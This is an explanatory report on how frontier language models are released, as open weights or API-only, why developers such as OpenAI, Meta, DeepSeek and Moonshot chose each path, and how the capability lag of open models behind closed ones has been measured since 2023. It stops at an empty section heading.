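# Open Weights or API-Only: How Frontier Language Models Are Released, and How Close Open Models Come in Coding

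## What does it mean to release a model's weights?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, including software, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer produces by training the model on enormous amounts of data. Some developers release the weights by posting them online, and a model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Other developers keep the weights private and offer the model only through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. A model offered only this way is called a closed model.

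Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 are closed. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is one of the largest open-weight models. The decision whether to publish weights is contentious mainly because it determines who controls the model afterwards. A developer that publishes weights gives an expensive and useful model to everyone, including people who mean harm, and cannot take it back.

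### How weights produce an answer

The software cuts the text of a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using the weights as multipliers. The final output is a score for every token the model could write next. The software picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again to get the next one. K3 has 93 layers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

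A model's weights are a file that doesn't change when the model answers a request. Anyone who has that file and the fairly short code for running it has the whole working model. An API user has neither and sees only the text they send and the text they get back.

### What changes hands

A 2024 report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, describes several things that having the weights allows and an API prevents or limits. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines, so confidential data never reaches the developer. Users can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, such as text in a language the developer neglected. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. Users can also shrink the model or merge it with others, and researchers can study how it arrives at its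 answers internally. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs, but on their own terms and with their own checks. People who have the weights can fine-tune the model without asking the developer, and can even remove refusals that the developer trained in.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up several controls. While it hosts the model, it can track what users do, limit how many requests they send and cut off those who break the rules. It can also run classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse, and update them when somebody finds a way around them. When Moonshot AI compared K3 with American models on its own coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity tasks, 10 of the 80 tasks triggered what it calls the "cyber guard" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These screens are not part of the weights, and the host can turn them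 off. TechInformed reported that US and British government evaluators tested closed American models for hacking ability with the system-level safeguards off, though the public versions have them on. Once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can also run the model without the developer's screens.

A host can also withdraw a model altogether. On the afternoon of Friday, June 12, 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company objected to how the government had handled the order, but it took both models offline that night, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model could not have carried out such an order.

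Hosting a model doesn't give complete control either. Users get forbidden answers from closed models by wording prompts to get around the safeguards, and NTIA notes that some have removed protections through the fine-tuning that APIs offer. But the host can at least respond to misuse it detects.

### Why publication is final

If a developer removes a model's weights from Hugging Face, the website where most developers post them, people who have already downloaded the weights still have exact copies and can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI made its Mixtral 8x7B model even harder to withdraw by releasing the weights over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users download pieces from one another and no single party can stop the distribution. A developer that later discovers a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. *The 2026 Singapore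 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists misuse that nobody can monitor, and resistance to control by any single developer, among the reasons countries share an interest in managing the risks of open-weight models.

NTIA points out, however, that people are more likely to run very large models in commercial data centres, where operators can receive legal demands such as takedown requests. A small model on a laptop cannot in practice be recalled. Copies of a model the size of K3 are just as permanent, but there are fewer places to run them.

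### Release as a scale

So far there have been two options, open and closed. The view that release is really a scale with several steps comes from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted five years of AI systems into six levels:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing beyond announcements, or a finished product | DeepMind's Gopher |
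| Gradual or staged | More over time | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | A chat window or web page | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Access from their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 at launch |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, by the BigScience community |

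More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but make its risks harder for the developer to control. At most of these levels, the developer can also restrict access to selected people. Solaiman considers these restrictions unreliable for downloadable models, since a researcher who has the file can send it to a colleague, though the restrictions still pose some obstacle.

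A developer gives up a little control when it moves from offering a chat window to offering an API, and nearly all the control described above when it moves from an API to downloadable weights, so most of the policy argument concerns that second step. The step from downloadable weights to a fully open release matters for a different reason, which has to do with the term "open source".

### Open weights, open source and licences

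Most downloadable models don't meet the definition of open-source AI published in 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, though people often call them "open source". Under the AI definition, everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To allow this, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot legally share if it describes that data fully.

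Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list OLMo and Pythia, both research projects, among the models that meet the definition, and Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral among those that do not. K3 does not meet it either, and changing its licence would not fix this, because the information about its training data is missing. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, notes that Moonshot has not disclosed the pretraining datasets or how it collected them. Someone with K3's weights can therefore modify the model freely but cannot rebuild it, and can only guess what data it was trained on.

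The licences attached to released weights vary widely. The MIT licence, originally written for ordinary software, allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays attached. The blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*, lists DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM among the Chinese model families released under MIT or the similar Apache 2.0 licence. It also describes the far more restrictive licence of MiniMax M2.7, which forbids commercial use without written permission.

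Moonshot has moved from a very permissive license to a more restrictive one. Its K2 model, released in July 2025, used the MIT license with an added requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the name "Kimi K2". Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 License keeps a similar requirement and adds a stricter one. A company that sells direct access to language models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. Purely internal use is exempt from both requirements.

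The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform that resells models is already above it. Before K3, those platforms could download a Kimi model and start selling access without speaking to Moonshot. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison gives the company some credit for consistently writing "open weight" and never "open source" (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

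### The hardware that a large model needs

A licence to run K3 is of little use without somewhere to put it. The memory a model needs is roughly the number of weights times the bits that store each one, divided by eight to give bytes. For a model of 3 trillion weights:

- at 8 bits each, 3 trillion bytes, or 3,000 gigabytes (GB)
- at 4 bits each, 1,500 GB

The largest consumer graphics cards hold 32 GB, so it would take 94 of them to hold the 8-bit version and 47 to hold the 4-bit one, not counting the memory needed for the conversation. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and most are stored at 4 bits. If all of them were, the file would be 1,400 GB, but it is 1,561 GB because some are stored at 16 bits. Spheron, a company that rents out computing power, calculated that a standard server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 data-centre chips has 2,304 GB and can hold the model, while one with eight of the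 slightly older B200s has 1,536 GB and falls about 25 GB short.

K3 is a "mixture of experts". It contains 896 blocks of weights called experts and uses only 16 of them, plus some shared parts, for each token, so about 104 billion weights are in use at any moment. As Featherless explains, this saves calculation but hardly any memory, because the next token may need any of the 896 experts and all of them have to be quickly accessible. Rounding the weights more coarsely does save memory. A version at roughly 2 bits per weight takes 861 GB and fits on one server with eight H200 chips, but it gives measurably worse results on long chains of reasoning.

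Featherless sells hosted access to K3, so it has an incentive to make self-hosting look expensive, but its figures are easy to check. Running the model at 4 bits takes two eight-chip H200 servers, which cost around $740,000 to buy. Renting the same sixteen chips at the median price of $4.29 per chip per hour comes to about $50,000 a month. Hyperstack, another vendor, ran K3 on 32 older H100s for a similar price, $64 an hour. At Moonshot's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, $50,000 would buy more than 3 billion output tokens, ignoring the lower charge for input, and very few organisations generate that many in a month.

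A hosting company can run the model at a far lower cost per token, because one copy of the weights in memory serves many customers at once and the chips are rarely idle. *SemiAnalysis' Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports a measured cost of $0.11 per million tokens, counting input and output together, on a large shared rack at the chip prices big cloud companies pay. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price.

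Most people who use a very large open-weight model therefore reach it through an API, as they would a closed one. But they can choose among hosts, and the model will not disappear if one company retires it. The hosts can monitor and ban their own customers, which restores some of the control the developer gave up. This control is weaker, because a banned customer can switch to another host or rent chips to run the model.

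### API first, weights later

Moonshot now opens its API days before it publishes the weights. K3 was available only on the company's own platform from July 16, 2026, until Moonshot released the weights on July 27. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI opened access to K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, on October 23 and promised the full weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported them on Hugging Face the morning after that deadline.

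For those eleven or twelve days the model is effectively closed. Moonshot is the only seller, which is presumably much of the attraction, and it can still watch how people use the model and change its mind about releasing the weights. The delay also gives others time to prepare. vLLM's *Kimi K3* recipe, a guide to running the model on widely used serving software, marked its settings "pre-release", and the American and British evaluators published a preliminary assessment of K3 before the weights were released.

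The interval is short for a safety measure. Solaiman describes the time between stages of a release as a period for studying harms and watching for abuse, and says substantial research of this kind takes at least weeks and sometimes years. Developers also cannot count on keeping to their own schedules. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

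The practice also makes it unclear when an open-weight model was released. When Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, it was "not yet open weights" (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), but its benchmark scores were already circulating as those of an open model. Anyone measuring how many months open models trail closed ones has to decide whether to count from the date a model becomes available or the date its weights do.

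## Which developers release frontier weights, and why?

As of December 2026, most developers keep their strongest language model closed. The main exceptions are the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which publish the weights of their most capable models. Anthropic sells Claude only as a closed model, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of some models but not their best. Until 2025, Meta was the best-known supporter of open release, and Moonshot kept its main models closed.

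### OpenAI withholds GPT-2 and sells GPT-3

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a smaller version, 8% of the full size. The full model has 1.5 billion weights, and K3 has almost 1,900 times as many. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model and that the company was "not sure" the decision was right. It hoped that withholding the full model would limit who reproduced it at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

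In May OpenAI moved to a staged release of GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time and sharing the two largest with selected partners. It released the full weights in November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down 6.72, so OpenAI reasoned that releasing the full model added little risk. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, had found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but conceded that it could not know of every threat.

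In June 2020 the company offered GPT-3 only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons:

- Sales would pay for its research.
- The models were so large that few organisations could run them, so an API would reach more people.
- OpenAI could cut off harmful uses.

The API was OpenAI's first product, so GPT-3 was the first model whose publication would have cost the company sales. When OpenAI (2024) described the decision to the US government, it repeated the reasons about revenue and misuse but left out the one about size. By then, independent hosts were selling cheap access to large open-weight models, so the argument about size was much weaker.

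### Meta and the LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. On March 3, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, Computing reported in *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Meta sent takedown orders to GitHub and Hugging Face but eventually gave up, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2023) in *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model*.

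In a 2023 letter, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have expected the leak. They accepted that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they complained that Meta seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks, and asked whether it had considered an API instead.

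Meta, by contrast, released Llama 2 in July 2023, free of charge for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) argued that this would give smaller businesses tools they could not afford to build, and that it was safer because thousands of developers would find and fix problems. The company had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. According to the senators' letter, Meta's chief AI scientist had already called open models key to the company's commercial success. This suggests that Meta had its own reasons for open release, though Vaughan-Nichols more or less presents the decision as forced by the leak of the first LLaMA.

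The Llama 2 licence shows that Meta did not want to help its competitors. Fortune (2023) reported that any company with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a licence, which affected only a few very large rivals. The licence also barred everyone from using Llama 2 to improve a competing language model. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) contrasts Meta's announcement with the position of OpenAI, which had moved in the opposite direction and now considered its earlier openness "just not wise".

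Mistral AI, which former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded in Paris in 2023, has released both open and closed models. It published its first models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and said its mission was to give developers the best open models. These made the company famous within months. In February 2024 it launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, which it intended to earn money from. It offered the model through its own API and Microsoft's cloud but did not release the weights.

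### Zuckerberg's case for open release

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and called it the first open model at the frontier. In an accompanying letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg made the business case for the release. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving one away did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also did not want a rival to control the AI inside Meta's products the way Apple sets the rules and fees for Meta's apps on its phones.

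Zuckerberg also predicted in the letter that Llama would develop like Linux, the free operating system that many companies improved until it displaced its proprietary competitors. He argued that Meta would benefit too if outsiders built tools and cheaper hardware around Llama. It had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs and letting suppliers standardise on them. He also argued that one release would give competitors little advantage, because they would soon have something as good anyway.

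Most of this argument depends on Meta not selling its models. It also assumes that Llama stays good enough for others to build on.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its effect on rivals

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence and let others train models on its outputs. Within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia's shares had their worst day in years. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that secrecy protects a company only briefly when technology moves fast, so DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they learned. He added that publishing earned respect and helped attract talented people. DeepSeek could take this view because Liang's hedge fund financed it.

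Other companies soon changed their policies. Baidu's chief executive had argued in 2024 that closed models were better, but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Moonshot published K2's weights in July, and one of its engineers, Justin Wong, later gave three reasons for doing so. Wong wrote that a closed K2 would have drawn a small fraction of the attention, and that outsiders had produced compressed versions within a day, which Moonshot's small team had no time to do. Wong also argued that publishing weights imposes discipline, because the company cannot hide a weak model behind extra software on its servers.

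Days after R1 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open release. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that the issue was not the company's top priority. In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after testing how dangerous the larger one became when fine-tuned for harm. In the announcement, OpenAI cited organisations that lacked the budget or flexibility to use closed models, and the value of having widely used open models made in the United States. It described the two models as a complement to those it hosted. Two days later, it launched its new flagship, GPT-5, without releasing the weights.

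### Meta closes its best models and reopens older ones

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 went badly. Critics alleged that the model's training data contained benchmark answers, which a Meta executive denied. In June, the company paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a reorganised laboratory, as *Life After Llama* recounts. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

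The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out closed in April 2026, though Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) gave an explanation it considered more candid, that a company trying to catch up does not want to show its rivals how its models work. This is plausible but incomplete, because Moonshot and DeepSeek were also trying to catch up and released their weights anyway. Zuckerberg had also argued in his letter two years earlier that a single release gives little away.

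Meta partly reversed course in August. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that the company published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a personal computer, more than a year after its last open release. Meta had trained it on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and warned against leaving superintelligence to a few institutions. Zuckerberg also presented American open models as an answer to Chinese ones and asked Washington to loosen restrictions on training data, according to Sunil's *Meta to release new AI model’s weights* (2026).

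Zuckerberg also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta released all 816 billion of them on October 15 as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains the release by saying that everyone should have access to the best models. But three days earlier Meta had launched a better model, which it offers through its API and its coding product (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). The release reversed Meta's closed course, but with conditions (Chen, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, 2026), including a licence that lets "many developers", though not all, use the model for free.

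Meta now sells access to its models, so the first premise of the 2024 letter no longer holds. Publishing Muse Wonder would let other hosts compete with Meta's own API. Publishing an older model hurts API sales much less and still attracts developers and goodwill.

### How each side makes money

A closed developer pays for training once and recovers the cost from its margin on each sale. Suppose training costs $500 million and the company earns $5 per million tokens after paying for hardware. It breaks even after selling 100 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights, hosts that paid nothing for training can undercut it. If that competition cuts its margin to $1 per million tokens, it has to sell 500 trillion tokens to break even. The margin over running costs can be large, as it was for K3 at launch.

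Publishing weights makes most sense for companies that earn their money from something other than selling access to models. Nvidia sells chips, which people need to run an open model no matter who trained it. Amazon and Alibaba rent out computers. Meta sells advertising, and cheap AI lowers the cost of running its apps. These companies may gain when a free model forces OpenAI or Anthropic to cut prices, since AI is a cost to them or attracts customers to their main business.

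A start-up such as Moonshot has no other business to support it, and its return from releasing weights is less direct. OpenAI lists brand, recruiting and a community of outside developers among the reasons companies publish weights. That community can be very valuable. When Llama was the leading open model, researchers in the United States and China ran their experiments on it, and their findings fed into later models. The default is now Alibaba's Qwen, according to Nathan Lambert's *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026). Lambert works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2 and describes himself as an advocate of open models.

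Publishing weights also helps Chinese developers reach customers who would not send their data to a server in China, since those customers can run the model elsewhere. Some buyers still do not want a Chinese model. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, whom Sunil quotes, sees "insatiable demand" for non-Chinese open models, which Meta could meet.

### Who publishes what in December 2026

Google sells its closed Gemini models and publishes a smaller family called Gemma. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), also by Lambert, cites Gemma, Nemotron and the models of the start-up Arcee AI as reasons to expect American open models to regain users from early 2027. Mistral resumed publishing its flagship in December 2025, when it released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0.

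Meta briefly had a claim to the most capable American open-weight model, but Amazon's Ergo had overtaken it by December 3, 2026, according to machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Releasing open weights suits Amazon's business because customers who choose an open model still need somewhere to run it.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). It had also sold Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max only as closed models, while publishing many smaller ones. Even the most popular source of open weights may therefore keep its best model closed.

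### Will the Chinese companies keep publishing?

The reasons Liang and Wong gave differ in how long they are likely to last. Publishing brings the most attention to a little-known company, which Moonshot no longer is. Help from outside developers continues for as long as the company publishes, but so does the loss of sales to other hosts. Secrecy may become more valuable if progress slows and a lead lasts longer. Distrust of Chinese servers seems the reason likely to last longest, since a Chinese company can do little about it by itself.

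Lambert thinks money will determine the supply of open models, which Interconnects describes as "fully dictated by economics". Many people and governments want these models, but their demand does not fund them. The Chinese laboratories need to appear close to the frontier to attract investors and users, which gives them a reason to publish strong models now. Lambert expected them to be the first to have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. The earlier essay adds that the market for open models is so crowded that only the most successful get used. Lambert expected this to push small and mid-sized developers into niches or other business plans.

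The evidence so far neither confirms nor refutes the prediction. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, and any effect of a shortage that began late in the year might not show until well into 2027. Moonshot's prices are also ambiguous. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, noted that K3 cost more than other Chinese models, which suggests Moonshot was trying to earn a margin. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot then priced K3.1 Pro a third lower than K3, at half the rates of Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder, but that DeepSeek and Xiaomi remained cheaper. The cut could reflect lower costs or stronger competition.

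Lambert points out that Chinese laboratories also speed one another up by building on each other's published work. This shared benefit alone gives a laboratory little reason to keep publishing, because it could stop and still read what the others release, though all of them would lose if several stopped.

Chinese developers seem more likely to restrict their open releases gradually than to end them suddenly. Moonshot already makes hosts pay for a licence and is the only seller of a model for a while before publishing the weights, while Alibaba publishes everything except its largest model. DeepSeek's permissive licences are the main evidence against this trend, but Liang adopted that policy when DeepSeek did not depend on outside investors or sales.

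### Major releases and the reasons given

| Date | Developer and model | Weights | Reason given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb–Nov 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | Withheld, then open in stages | Fear of deceptive text at scale; later, no strong evidence of misuse |
| June 2020 | OpenAI, GPT-3 | Closed | Revenue, difficulty of running the model, control of misuse |
| Feb 2023 | Meta, LLaMA | Approved researchers only, then leaked | Research into bias, toxicity and misinformation |
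| July 2023 | Meta, Llama 2 | Open | Wider opportunity, and safety through outside testing |
| Dec 2023 | Mistral, Mixtral 8x7B | Open | Giving developers the best open models |
| July 2024 | Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | Open | Avoiding dependence on rivals; cheaper and better tools |
| Jan 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | Open | Secrecy protects only briefly; openness attracts talent (Liang, 2024) |
| July 2025 | Moonshot, Kimi K2 | Open | Attention, outside help, technical discipline (Wong) |
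| Aug 2025 | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Open | Access for smaller organisations; American open models |
| Apr 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Closed | Meta hoped to open later versions |
| Oct 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark Open | Open | Access to advanced models for everyone |

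## How has the gap between open and closed models changed since 2023?

Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By the summer of 2024 they had almost caught up with the best closed models, but closed models then pulled further ahead. Since then open models have mostly trailed by two to six months, depending on who measures and how.

### Measuring the gap in time and in points

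The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model can be measured in points or in months. The gap in points is the difference between their benchmark scores on a given date. The gap in months, or lag, is the time between the first closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model reaching the same score. Months are easier to interpret because points mean different things on different scales.

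*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1, 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so the lag at release was 64 days. By December 3 it had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open model. Claude Fable 5.2 led that day with 368, 31 points ahead of K3.1 Pro.

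The lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open model, then drops. Lags measured on release days are therefore low points, and the average over all days is longer. Using the day Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro's API, instead of the day it published the weights, would have given a lag of 52 days.

Closed models' scores rise in jumps, so an open model's score usually falls between those of two closed models. Raschka measures the lag from the higher-scoring of the two, which is also the more recent, so the lag is shorter. An open model can therefore be listed as 64 days behind a closed model and still score slightly below it.

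These figures are also only backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an analysis from July, distinguishes the backward-looking gap from the forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. It estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it was released, but that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch. The 11-month figure is a forecast, with a range of about 9 to 14 months, and depends on both sides keeping to their past trends.

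### What the Epoch Capabilities Index combines

No single benchmark covers the whole period since 2023, because current models score close to 100% on the tests used for GPT-4, and 2023 models would score close to zero on many current tests. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach, which resembles item response theory, a statistical method for comparing students who sat different exams.

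The index rests on three quantities, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The formula for the score a model should get is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

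Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to fit the scores it has. It doesn't need a score for every model on every test, because models with scores on both an old test and a new one link the two. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between them.

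According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current version uses 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. The tasks include research-level mathematics, software repair, chess puzzles, expert exam questions and operating a computer desktop. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other results from outside leaderboards. For many older tests, it relies on scores developers reported for their own models. It keeps each model's best result on each benchmark, corrects multiple-choice tests for guessing, and leaves out models with fewer than four results.

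The scores are less stable than the two fixed points suggest. Epoch AI scored the July 2025 version of Kimi K2 at about 135 in October 2025 and at about 141 in its May 2026 data. That six-point shift is almost as large as the gap between open and closed models. A single number also doesn't show differences between skills. In cybersecurity, for example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026.

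### From a year to a few months

Epoch AI's first estimate, which predates the index, put the best open models about a year behind closed ones, TIME reported in November 2024. Epoch AI had analysed the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of models released since 2018. Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after that model came out. The gap varied widely between benchmarks, and Epoch AI later summarised it as 5 to 22 months.

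TIME added that Llama 4 might shrink the gap further if Meta released it openly. Meta did so in April 2025, but in Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Llama 4 Maverick scored almost three points below a DeepSeek-V3 update released two weeks before it.

In October 2025, Epoch AI used the index to measure the average lag since January 2023 and found it was much shorter. Its headline figure was three months, and its more exact estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The average gap in index scores was seven points, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, with an interval of 0 to 14. For about seven weeks in 2024 there was no measurable gap, because Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

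Llama 3.1 405B was 16 months behind the frontier in one analysis and level with it in another. Raschka, using a third scale, puts it 71 days behind. These estimates differ partly because the closed frontier barely moved in that period. On the index, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, a gain of four points in 15 months. With progress that slow, a difference of a point or two in an open model's score can change its estimated lag by most of a year. Estimates for 2023 and early 2024 are therefore much rougher than later ones.

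The claim that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 is safer, because several measurements support it. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, though it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses a separate test, WeirdML, and also finds that Llama's 405B model took more than a year to catch up.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. The gap in capability scores was eight points (interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI describes the four-month lag as a slight widening from an earlier estimate of three months, but the two estimates aren't strictly comparable because the earlier one averaged across capability levels over almost three years, while the later one averaged the daily lag over five months.

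Both estimates are also lenient. In the May calculation, an open model counted as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the simulated versions of the index, so it could still be somewhat worse. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

This can be checked against the vertical gap of eight points. The closed frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, gaining eight points takes almost seven months, so six months seems a better description of the lag in early 2026 than four. Even six months may be too short because, according to Epoch AI, open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

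### Lags at release

Raschka covers May 2024 to December 2026 with a different scale, the Progress Index. *AI Trends*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, explains that this index is also based on item response theory and draws on the evaluations the company uses. The company's better-known Intelligence Index is unsuitable for comparisons over several years because its tests change from one version to the next.

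| Open-weight model | Weights public | Closed model at the same level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 175 days |

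Raschka names the closed model only for the last two rows. The others are inferred by counting back to the day OpenAI released each model.

The lag at release did not decline steadily across these five models. It was about as long for K3.1 Pro in 2026 as for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, with longer lags in between. The chart begins in the month OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the 71-day lag for Llama could be an underestimate if an older closed model had already reached Llama's score.

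The 175-day lag is for Ergo, the best American open model, and K3.1 Pro was already ahead of it. On December 3 the two models were about three months apart. The order was reversed in 2024, when Meta had the strongest open model, which is one reason comparisons between countries give longer lags for the whole period. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by 14 months at most.

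*How far behind is open-source AI?* covers the months between these releases in more detail. It tracked 324 open models up to June 2026 and plotted the 23 that scored higher than every earlier open model. It used the Intelligence Index, so its scores are less comparable over time. Open models' lag behind closed ones peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. The lag was shortest in April 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 2.2 months. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

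The lag peaked within half a year of Llama's near parity with closed models. OpenAI had meanwhile introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. DeepSeek-V3 was not a reasoning model. Less than a month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that cut the lag on Raschka's scale to 130 days.

### Does the gap close twice as fast each time?

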